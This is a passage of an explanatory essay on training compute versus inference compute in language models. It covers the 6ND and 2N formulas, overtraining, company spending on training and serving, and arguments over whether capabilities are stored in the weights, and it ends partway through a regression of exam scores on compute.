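# Training compute and inference compute in frontier language models, and what their ratio says about where capabilities come from

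## How training compute and inference compute are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce longer text. A token is usually a little shorter than a word. In Meta's Llama 3 models, English text averages 3.94 characters per token, according to their technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

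A language model's predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model therefore requires computation once to set its weights (training compute) and again every time someone runs it (inference compute). The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, so it measures the amount of computation rather than its speed.

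When a model solves a hard problem, the ability to solve it may already have been in the weights, or the model may have worked out the solution at run time with the computation it spent on that problem. Training a current model takes tens of trillions of times as much arithmetic as generating one token with it. Whether this ratio is evidence that the ability was in the weights depends on where the ratio comes from, which a simple calculation can show.

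### What happens in training and in use

Most training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A forward pass sends tokens through the model's layers in order to produce a prediction, and the software measures the prediction's error against the actual next token. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The software adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process on more text. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

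Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, changes that. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training that is now central to models that solve mathematical and programming problems. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A checking program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

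Running a trained model requires only forward passes, one for each token it writes. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, which is intermediate text in which they try steps and correct them. If the chain is 10,000 tokens long, the model makes 10,000 forward passes before the answer begins. The weights are the same in every pass, and only the input text grows.

### Two operations per weight, or six

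Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication (weight times input) and one addition (the product is added to a running sum), so a forward pass through N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

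The backward pass costs twice as much, and the reason is simple. For every table of weights it has to compute two things: how the error depends on the weights in the table, and how it depends on the numbers that came into the table. The weights' share is what the training update needs. The inputs' share goes to the layer before, which cannot compute its own corrections without it. Each is a multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass comes to 4N, a derivation that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter written at Google DeepMind, carries out matrix by matrix. Forward and backward together make 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

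training compute ≈ 6ND

inference compute per token ≈ 2N

These approximations are decent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared 6ND with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count ranged from 1 percent below 6ND to 10 percent above it.

Dividing one formula by the other gives the per-token ratio:

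6ND / 2N = 3D

Model size cancels out, so the ratio is three times the number of training tokens. A high ratio therefore means that a model was trained on a lot of text, whatever its size. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. The largest took more than four times as much training compute as the smallest (1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 3.7 × 10²³), but the ratio is 108 trillion for all three.

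The model with the best documentation at large scale is Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters. Meta published both N and D, whereas for closed models outsiders have to estimate them. The sums are short:

- Training: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Meta itself gives for pretraining.
- One generated token: 2 × 405 billion = 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- Ratio: 3 × 15.6 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10¹³, or 47 trillion.

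Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 41 percent of its theoretical maximum. At that pace, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 67 days. The model would have to generate 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A single task that takes ten million tokens uses about one 4.7-millionth of the training compute, so anyone who quotes a ratio of training to inference compute has to say whether it is per token or per task.

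### The square-root rule

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, observed that the compute for a single inference (one forward pass) was usually close to the square root of the training compute across language models published since 2012. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per pass. The square root of 3 × 10²³ is about 5.5 × 10¹¹, which is within a factor of two of the actual figure.

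With a fixed number of FLOP, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best split and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher used the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

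Putting D = 20N into the training formula gives:

training compute ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N²

At 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes about 120N² operations, because N sets both the size of the model and the amount of text. The square root of that is about 11N. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token, so inference compute per token is a bit under a fifth of the square root of training compute, whatever the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Had that held up, inference compute per token would have grown at that rate too, rather than as the square root.

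The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is uncertain. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies about 60 tokens per parameter for a model with 67 billion parameters. Meta's experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its budget, or about 41 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers the best ratio. These differences have little effect on the square-root relationship. As long as tokens and parameters grow roughly in proportion, a different ratio shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

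### Training past the optimum

What does break the rule is that "compute-optimal" means optimal for training alone. A company that expects many users also pays 2N for every token it serves, and so has a reason to prefer a smaller model trained for longer. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, add the two costs together. With the standard factors, a model that generates Q tokens over its life costs

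6ND + 2NQ

and when Q is large, a cut in N is worth a great deal of extra D. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla results that a developer can make inference about 5 times cheaper at equal performance by spending about 16 times as much on training. That sounds like a terrible bargain. But the extra training costs about 90ND (N and D being those of the original model), each generated token saves 1.6N, and so the smaller model has paid for itself once it has generated about 56 times as many tokens as the original trained on. For an original trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that is near 80 trillion. This is the far end of the trade, and milder overtraining pays off sooner.

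Meta deliberately trained its smaller Llama 3 models on more data than is compute-optimal, and reports that they outperform compute-optimal models that use the same amount of inference compute. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

Additional text raises training compute and leaves the cost of a forward pass where it was, so such models fall below the square-root line. If k is the number of training tokens per parameter, the per-token cost is √(2/(3k)) times the square root of training compute:

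| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per generated token | Per-token ratio (3D) | Per-token FLOP ÷ √(training FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion | 0.62 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 trillion | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 47 trillion | 0.13 |
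| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 45 trillion | 0.019 |

Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B used similar amounts of training compute, but their ratios of training to inference compute differ by a factor of ten. The two Llama models have almost the same ratio, even though one used fifty times as much training compute as the other.

Overtraining has become normal. Somala and Edelman, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, reported in August 2025 that the amount of training data per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones used about 20 times the Chinchilla proportion, or 400 tokens per parameter. At that level, a forward pass on one token takes about a twenty-fifth of the square root of training compute, with both measured in FLOP. Part of the growth in the ratio of training compute to inference compute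 reflects how much use companies expect their models to get, which affects serving costs but has no direct bearing on where capabilities come from.

### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas leave out attention, the operation by which a model relates the current token to the earlier ones in its context. The comparisons between tokens use no weights, so 2N doesn't count them, and the compute they require grows with the length of the text. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, lists the operations for Llama 3. The 405B model has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers in each layer, so every token already in the context adds about 8.3 million FLOP to the compute for the next one. This adds 8 percent to 2N after 8,000 tokens and doubles it after about 98,000. A token written at the end of the full context of 128,000 takes 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP, and the ratio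 for that token drops from 47 trillion to about 20 trillion.

This error is smaller in training, because Meta did most of its pretraining on sequences of 8,000 tokens. Attention adds only about 4 percent to the compute at that length, by the formula in *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-writing model. The 2N estimate therefore understates compute mainly for long chains of thought. The error also becomes significant at shorter lengths in smaller models. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention starts to dominate at around 32,000 tokens for a 27-billion-parameter model.

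A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters, those that work on any one token. Trinity Large, another model in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the total parameter count would overstate that by a factor of 31. It would overstate inference compute per token by the same factor, so the ratio of training to inference compute would not change. But it would distort the result of the square-root rule and any judgement about overtraining. For example, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per total parameter, which is about the Chinchilla proportion, but 400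 per active parameter.

A token in the user's prompt needs a forward pass just as a generated one does, so by the formula it takes the same 2N FLOP. An agent that reads a large body of code to write a short correction therefore uses most of its FLOP on reading. Generating a token can still take considerably more time and money than reading one, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but must write its output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, and they do relatively little arithmetic with them. They must also hold the key-value cache, which stores results for all the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. How To Scale Your Model puts the size of that cache at 8 gibibytes for a mid-sized model with 8,000 tokens of context.

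Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the training formula. Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in RL the model must first generate the text, at 2N per token, and then train on it, at about 6N, for a total of about 8N. If a developer adds R tokens of rollouts to D tokens of pretraining and trains on each rollout once, the per-token ratio becomes 3D + 4R. This is a simplification, since a discarded rollout takes only 2N per token, and each extra round of updates on the same rollout adds another 6N. The adjustment hardly matters for Llama 3, because Meta chose simpler post-training methods over more complex RL algorithms. For a model with a trillion tokens of rollouts, the RL term would add 4 trillion to the ratio, and a quarter of the compute behind that term would be inference counted as training.

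## What the ratio is for real models and companies

A finished model's training compute is fixed, but its inference compute can be measured over one token, one answer, a day-long agent task, or a year of service to all users. The ratio of training to inference compute falls from tens of trillions for one token to somewhere around one for a year of service.

### One open model, four denominators

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example because DeepSeek published both numbers used in the formulas: 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each training token, the training run comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

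| Training compute divided by | Tokens | Inference compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 1 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 44 trillion |
| One ordinary answer | 1,000 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 44 billion |
| One long agent task | 100 million | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 440,000 |
| A year of serving all users | 44 trillion, if serving is to equal training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The figure of 1,000 tokens for an ordinary answer is an assumption, based on a short question and a reply of several hundred words. If the model first writes a 10,000-token chain of thought, the ratio drops to 4 billion.

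Some projects use more than 100 million tokens, which is a very large number for one task. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, describes a September 2026 project in which about 950 agents running Anthropic's Claude models searched biological datasets for 21 hours. They used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each, and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if DeepSeek-V3 had processed the same number of tokens, the project would have taken 1/211,000 of the compute used to train that model.

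The last row of the table shows how many tokens the model would have to process in a year for serving to use as much compute as training did. The answer is 44 trillion, or about 120 billion a day, which is not much for a popular product. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. If a billion people each asked DeepSeek-V3 for one ordinary answer a week, the model would process 52 trillion tokens in a year, and serving would have used as much compute as training after about ten months.

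### GPT-6 Astra

For the largest current models, both numbers in the ratio are estimates. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's model database, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, has the highest training compute estimate in the database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 286 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI has not disclosed how many active parameters GPT-6 Astra has, so the per-token ratio depends on a guess.

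Dividing the ratio by three gives the number of training tokens that the guess implies, which is a useful check. The table below gives this number for 10¹¹ and 10¹² active parameters. It also gives the model sizes that would result in 400 training tokens per active parameter, the level Epoch AI reported for recent open models, and 20, the Chinchilla proportion.

| Active parameters | FLOP per token | Per-token ratio | Implied training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
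| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4,700 trillion | 1,570 trillion | 15,700 |
| 630 billion | 1.3 × 10¹² | 750 trillion | 250 trillion | 400 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹² | 470 trillion | 157 trillion | 157 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 × 10¹² | 170 trillion | 56 trillion | 20 |

With 100 billion active parameters, the implied training set is implausibly large for ordinary pretraining. It is over 40 times the 36 trillion tokens used for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and at 15,700 tokens per parameter, the model would be eight times as overtrained as Llama 3 8B. With a trillion active parameters, the implied training set is 157 trillion tokens, a little over four times the Qwen3 figure. That seems feasible, because the count includes repeated passes over the same text and text that other models generated.

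The design of open models is evidence to the contrary. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, and at the same proportion about 150 billion of them would be active. GPT-6 Astra would need about 11 trillion parameters in total to have 630 billion active at that proportion. So either GPT-6 Astra is much larger than the open models, or it uses a larger share of its parameters for each token, or its training involved far more tokens than any developer has reported, or the compute estimate is too high.

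A ratio of a few hundred trillion fits best with how developers have trained other large models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter, and keeping that proportion at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 2 trillion parameters, 78 trillion tokens and a ratio of about 230 trillion. A much sparser model could have a ratio in the thousands of trillions.

Spending some of the training compute on RL doesn't change the ratio, but it makes the implied token count an upper limit on the amount of pretraining text. Suppose a model has a trillion active parameters and half of its training compute went to RL, at about 8N FLOP per rollout token. Instead of 157 trillion pretraining tokens, it would have trained on 78 trillion pretraining tokens and 59 trillion rollout tokens. The total training compute and the compute needed to generate a token are unchanged, so the ratio is still 470 trillion.

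GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest model. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic's absence from the top of the list doesn't show that its models are smaller.

### What companies spend on training and on serving

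Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and the best evidence on a year of serving is the dollar figures in their accounts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, a ratio of 1.5.

Both numbers come from reporting by the news site The Information. The first is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models, which Epoch AI takes to cover all research compute. Anthropic reportedly had a gross margin of 40 percent on 4.5 billion dollars of revenue, so the second number is the remaining 60 percent, the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. The two numbers add up to the 6.8 billion dollars of cloud spending that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives for Anthropic in that year, but that figure also comes from The Information,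 so the agreement is weak confirmation.

Firmer figures exist for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because they had to publish detailed finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these documents to estimate how much of a company's research compute spending goes into the models it releases. They converted the training FLOP of each released model to dollars, using assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, and divided by the company's research compute spending. They had earlier figures for OpenAI in 2024.

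| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research ÷ inference | Final runs as share of research compute | Final runs ÷ inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 2.8 | 9.6% | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | unknown | 0.15 to 0.34, if the share is as elsewhere |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | 22.6% | 0.8 |
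| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | 12.3% | 2.5 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and is approximate because the periods do not match exactly. OpenAI's inference figure is its reported 6.8 billion dollars of cloud spending in 2024 minus the part spent on research. It excludes OpenAI models that Microsoft ran for its own customers, which could have added up to a quarter to OpenAI's computing fleet. Anthropic's accounts include the equivalent costs at its cloud partners, so the two companies' ratios are not strictly comparable. Z.ai's ratio of 20 is mostly due to how few customers it had; its revenue was 27 million dollars in six months.

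Whether companies spend more on training or inference depends on what counts as training. All four companies spent more on research compute than on inference, but final training runs were a small part of research compute. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about a quarter as much on final runs as on inference. For Anthropic, the fraction would be between a seventh and a third, if final runs' share of its research compute was within the range of the other three companies.

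MiniMax's 22.6 percent share is less of an exception than it looks, because about 40 percent of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that model's cost at between 5 and 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, which is an underestimate because the research total still includes work on video. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, since they can copy what works and so need fewer experiments. Z.ai doesn't fit that pattern, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds.

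Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much larger. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to list its shares. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it spent 8.945 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of 16.286 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this spending went to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. More than half divided by less than a third gives a ratio above 1.5, so research was at least as dominant as in 2025.

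This happened while Anthropic's sales were growing very fast. Serving compute was less than a third of 8.945 billion dollars, or under 3 billion. That is less than 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 60 cents for 2025. Cheaper serving or a different definition of serving costs could explain part of the drop. Either way, revenue is a poor way to estimate how much inference a company runs.

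Compute and infrastructure expense then jumped to 9.863 billion dollars in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters together, according to an amendment to the filing reported by Sacra. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this annual rate of nearly 40 billion dollars with 433 million in 2023, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. No breakdown of the third-quarter total has been published, so we can't tell whether the balance between research and serving changed.

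Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) also gives some compute figures, but they break down research compute and exclude serving. Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research.

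AI-driven research matters for the ratio because agents that write code or run experiments for a laboratory use inference compute, which company accounts record as research. The split between research and inference spending in those accounts therefore shows who used the compute, but only partly what kind of computation it was. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding from October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

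### From dollars back to FLOP

A dollar buys different amounts of arithmetic depending on the chip, the contract and the work. Denain and Wu convert between the two as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between 1.1 and 5.3 billion dollars, assuming a price of 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per chip-hour, a peak of 989 trillion operations a second (the figure for Nvidia's H800 chip), and 15 to 35 percent utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves during pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026. The Astra run, OpenAI's largest known, would account for 2 to 11 percent of that budget. Newer chips would make the run cheaper, and a large share of RL would make it more expensive.

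A calculation from the number of chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 20 percent utilisation, the fleet would do all the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in 16 days, leaving the other 349 days of the year for experiments, other models and users.

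Serving usually gets less arithmetic out of a chip than pretraining does. For RL, which is largely text generation, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At the middle of each range, a dollar spent on generation buys between a half and a seventh as many FLOP as a dollar spent on pretraining. If the same applied to Anthropic in 2025, final runs that cost a seventh to a third as much as serving would have used between a third and two and a half times as many FLOP. Experiments also tend to use chips poorly, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs, so converting dollars to FLOP could raise or lower the ratio for research as a whole.

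Even comparisons between companies depend on the unit. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. The electrical power of its data centres at the end of that year was about 75 percent of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo to investors that Epoch AI cites with some caution. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference between the two percentages. Prices also change within months. Anthropic attributed its lower margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to 5 billion dollars of short-term compute at higher prices.

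### The uncertainties, largest first

The figures below are rough, and each applies to a particular version of the ratio. A tenfold error makes little practical difference to a per-token ratio in the hundreds of trillions, but in the yearly ratio it would change whether training or serving appears to use more compute.

| Source of uncertainty | What it affects | Possible size |
| --- | --- | --- |
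| Hidden reasoning and parallel attempts | Ratio per answer or task | A factor of 1,000 or more |
| Memory bandwidth | Cost of generating a token, compared with its FLOP | Up to 300 for a single user, much less with many |
| Cached input | Ratio per agent task | About 100 for a task of 200 steps |
| Undisclosed active parameters | Ratio per token for closed models | About 10 |
| Whether experiments count as training | Yearly ratio | 4 to 10 |
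| Chip utilisation | Conversion of dollars to FLOP | 2 to 7 |
| RL's share of training | Ratio calculated from pretraining tokens | About 2 if RL matches pretraining |
| Numerical precision | Cost of one FLOP | About 2 |

**Hidden reasoning and parallel attempts.** The length of an answer is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it. A model might generate 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 500-token reply, which multiplies the generated tokens by 21. If the system makes 100 such attempts in parallel and returns the best, the factor is 2,100. An estimate of inference compute based on the visible text would be too low by that factor, so a claim about the compute used on a hard problem needs to count the tokens from all attempts, including the failed ones.

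**Memory bandwidth.** Fetching the active weights from memory for each new token can take far longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Fetching DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights, at one byte each, would take 11 milliseconds, while the 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token would take 0.04 milliseconds at full speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Providers reduce this waste by generating tokens for many users at once, so each fetch serves all of them.

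FLOP is thus a poor proxy for the cost of generation, and it also doesn't reflect improvements in chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li used Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to estimate how much agent work the world's AI chips can do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

**Cached input.** At each step of an agent's task, the model receives everything that has happened so far. If a task has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final context is 400,000 tokens long, but the inputs of all the steps add up to about 40 million. If the provider has cached the results for earlier tokens, the model only needs a forward pass for the new ones, and the 2N formula applies to 400,000 tokens instead of 40 million. A reported total of 100 million tokens can therefore represent very different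 amounts of computation, depending on whether it counts the same text again at every step. Caching doesn't remove the compute needed for attention to the earlier tokens.

**Undisclosed parameters.** Outsiders can try to estimate a closed model's active parameters from its price or speed, but both also depend on other things. Sacra lists prices of $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If price were proportional to active parameters, Fable would have five times as many as Sonnet. But price also includes a profit margin, and a company can cut a model's price without making the model smaller. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

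Speed is also an unreliable guide to a model's size. A September 2026 study that Epoch AI lists found that the time before the first word of a reply grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models, and almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. So with long inputs, a difference in speed may reflect how a model handles attention more than how many weights it has. The implied number of training tokens is a better constraint on size because it makes the lowest guesses for GPT-6 Astra hard to believe, but it depends on an uncertain compute estimate.

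**Experiments.** Counting all research compute as training multiplies training compute by 4.4 at MiniMax and 10.4 at OpenAI. Experiments belong in an estimate of what a model cost to develop, but most don't belong in an estimate of how much computation shaped a particular set of weights, because they usually affect the released weights only through the decisions developers make based on the results.

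**Reinforcement learning.** If RL for DeepSeek-V3 used about 11 trillion tokens of rollouts, it would take as much compute as pretraining and double the per-token ratio to 89 trillion. The effect on cost could be larger, because at the utilisation rates above, RL would take two to seven times as much chip time as pretraining for the same FLOP. If an estimate of total training compute already includes RL, as the definition of a final run in Denain and Wu does, adding RL again would count it twice.

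**Numerical precision.** A FLOP is one operation regardless of how many bits the numbers have, but an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a developer trains in 16-bit and serves in 8-bit, a training operation takes about twice as much chip time as a serving operation at equal utilisation. The 16 days for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's fleet would become 32 if the whole run used 16-bit arithmetic.

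## The view that ability is stored in the weights during training

On one view, a language model gets nearly all its ability from training, and generating text mostly reads out what the weights already hold. The simplest argument for this is the ratio of training to inference compute. A skill such as debugging code depends on a very unusual setting of the weights. Training searches for that setting by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to the weights, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Generating one token takes less than a forty-trillionth of that, which is far too little to repeat the search, so the skill must already be in the weights.

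According to the compute formulas, writing a 10,000-token answer uses as much compute as training on about 3,300 tokens, or roughly five pages of English. No one expects a network with random weights to learn calculus from five pages, so a model that solves a calculus problem within 10,000 tokens must have learned most of what it needed beforehand.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs* (2023) that training compute measures the intelligence of models with the same architecture and training method fairly well, much as dollars measure wealth within one country and period. Pretraining took more than 99.9 percent of training compute at the time, and Barak credited the pretrained model with more than 99.9 percent of the intelligence. That share of compute is out of date, because developers now spend far more on RL. It is also doubtful that a share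 of compute translates into the same share of ability. Barak noted that small, well-tuned models did respectably in public chatbot comparisons against models with roughly 100 times their training compute, but he attributed this to usefulness rather than intelligence.

A more recent defence, Steven Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), measures each stage of training by how much it raises the probability of success, counting every doubling as one bit. In an invented example, random text solves a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, and RL raises it to 90 percent. Pretraining then contributes 322 bits and RL contributes 10. By the same measure, k independent attempts at run time raise the probability of success at most k-fold, so a thousand attempts add at most 10 bits and 47 trillion add at most 45.

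But the result depends heavily on the starting point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability of generating one particular 20-token answer at random is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many of the 322 bits therefore go toward merely producing text that looks like English. The last 10 bits separate a model that almost always fails from one that almost always succeeds, and Byrnes agrees that this difference matters a lot in practice.

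### Direct and amortised optimisation

The idea that training searches and generation reads out has a more precise form. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, distinguishes two ways of solving problems. In simplified notation:

direct: for each new problem x, search for the answer y with the lowest loss

amortised: once, find the parameters φ that make f_φ(x) match known solutions as closely as possible; then answer each new x with f_φ(x)

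A chess program that searches through possible moves afresh on every turn is a direct optimiser. It needs only the rules and a lot of compute, and with enough compute it can play arbitrarily well. A network that has learned from millions of games to pick a good move directly from the position is an amortised optimiser. Collecting the games and training the network takes a lot of work, but each move then takes only one forward pass, so the initial work is spread over all later moves.

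Pretraining is amortised optimisation on a very large scale, and generating a token applies the learned mapping once. Millidge is fairly uncertain but thinks a forward pass leaves little room for search, because it has a fixed length and can't branch or loop. A forward pass in Llama 3.1 405B goes through 126 layers, so any reasoning within one token has to fit into about 126 successive steps.

The two kinds of optimiser also have different limits. With unlimited compute, a direct optimiser finds the best possible answer, whereas an amortised one finds the best fit to its examples. A better fit won't help if a problem requires something much better than any of the examples. Millidge illustrates this by imagining a future GPT model being asked for a textbook from 2100. A model that predicts today's internet perfectly would write what people today imagine such a textbook to contain.

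This would severely limit language models if they were purely amortised, but Millidge describes chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation. The model applies a learned mapping at each token, and across many tokens it can try one approach, see that it fails and try another. The distinction therefore supports the view much better for a single token than for a long task.

### Training compute and exam scores

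If training puts the ability into the weights, models with more training compute should do better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as 6ND and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Then they fitted this equation:

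ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own know-how, and the remainder is specific to one model. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a model from 50 percent to 69 percent.

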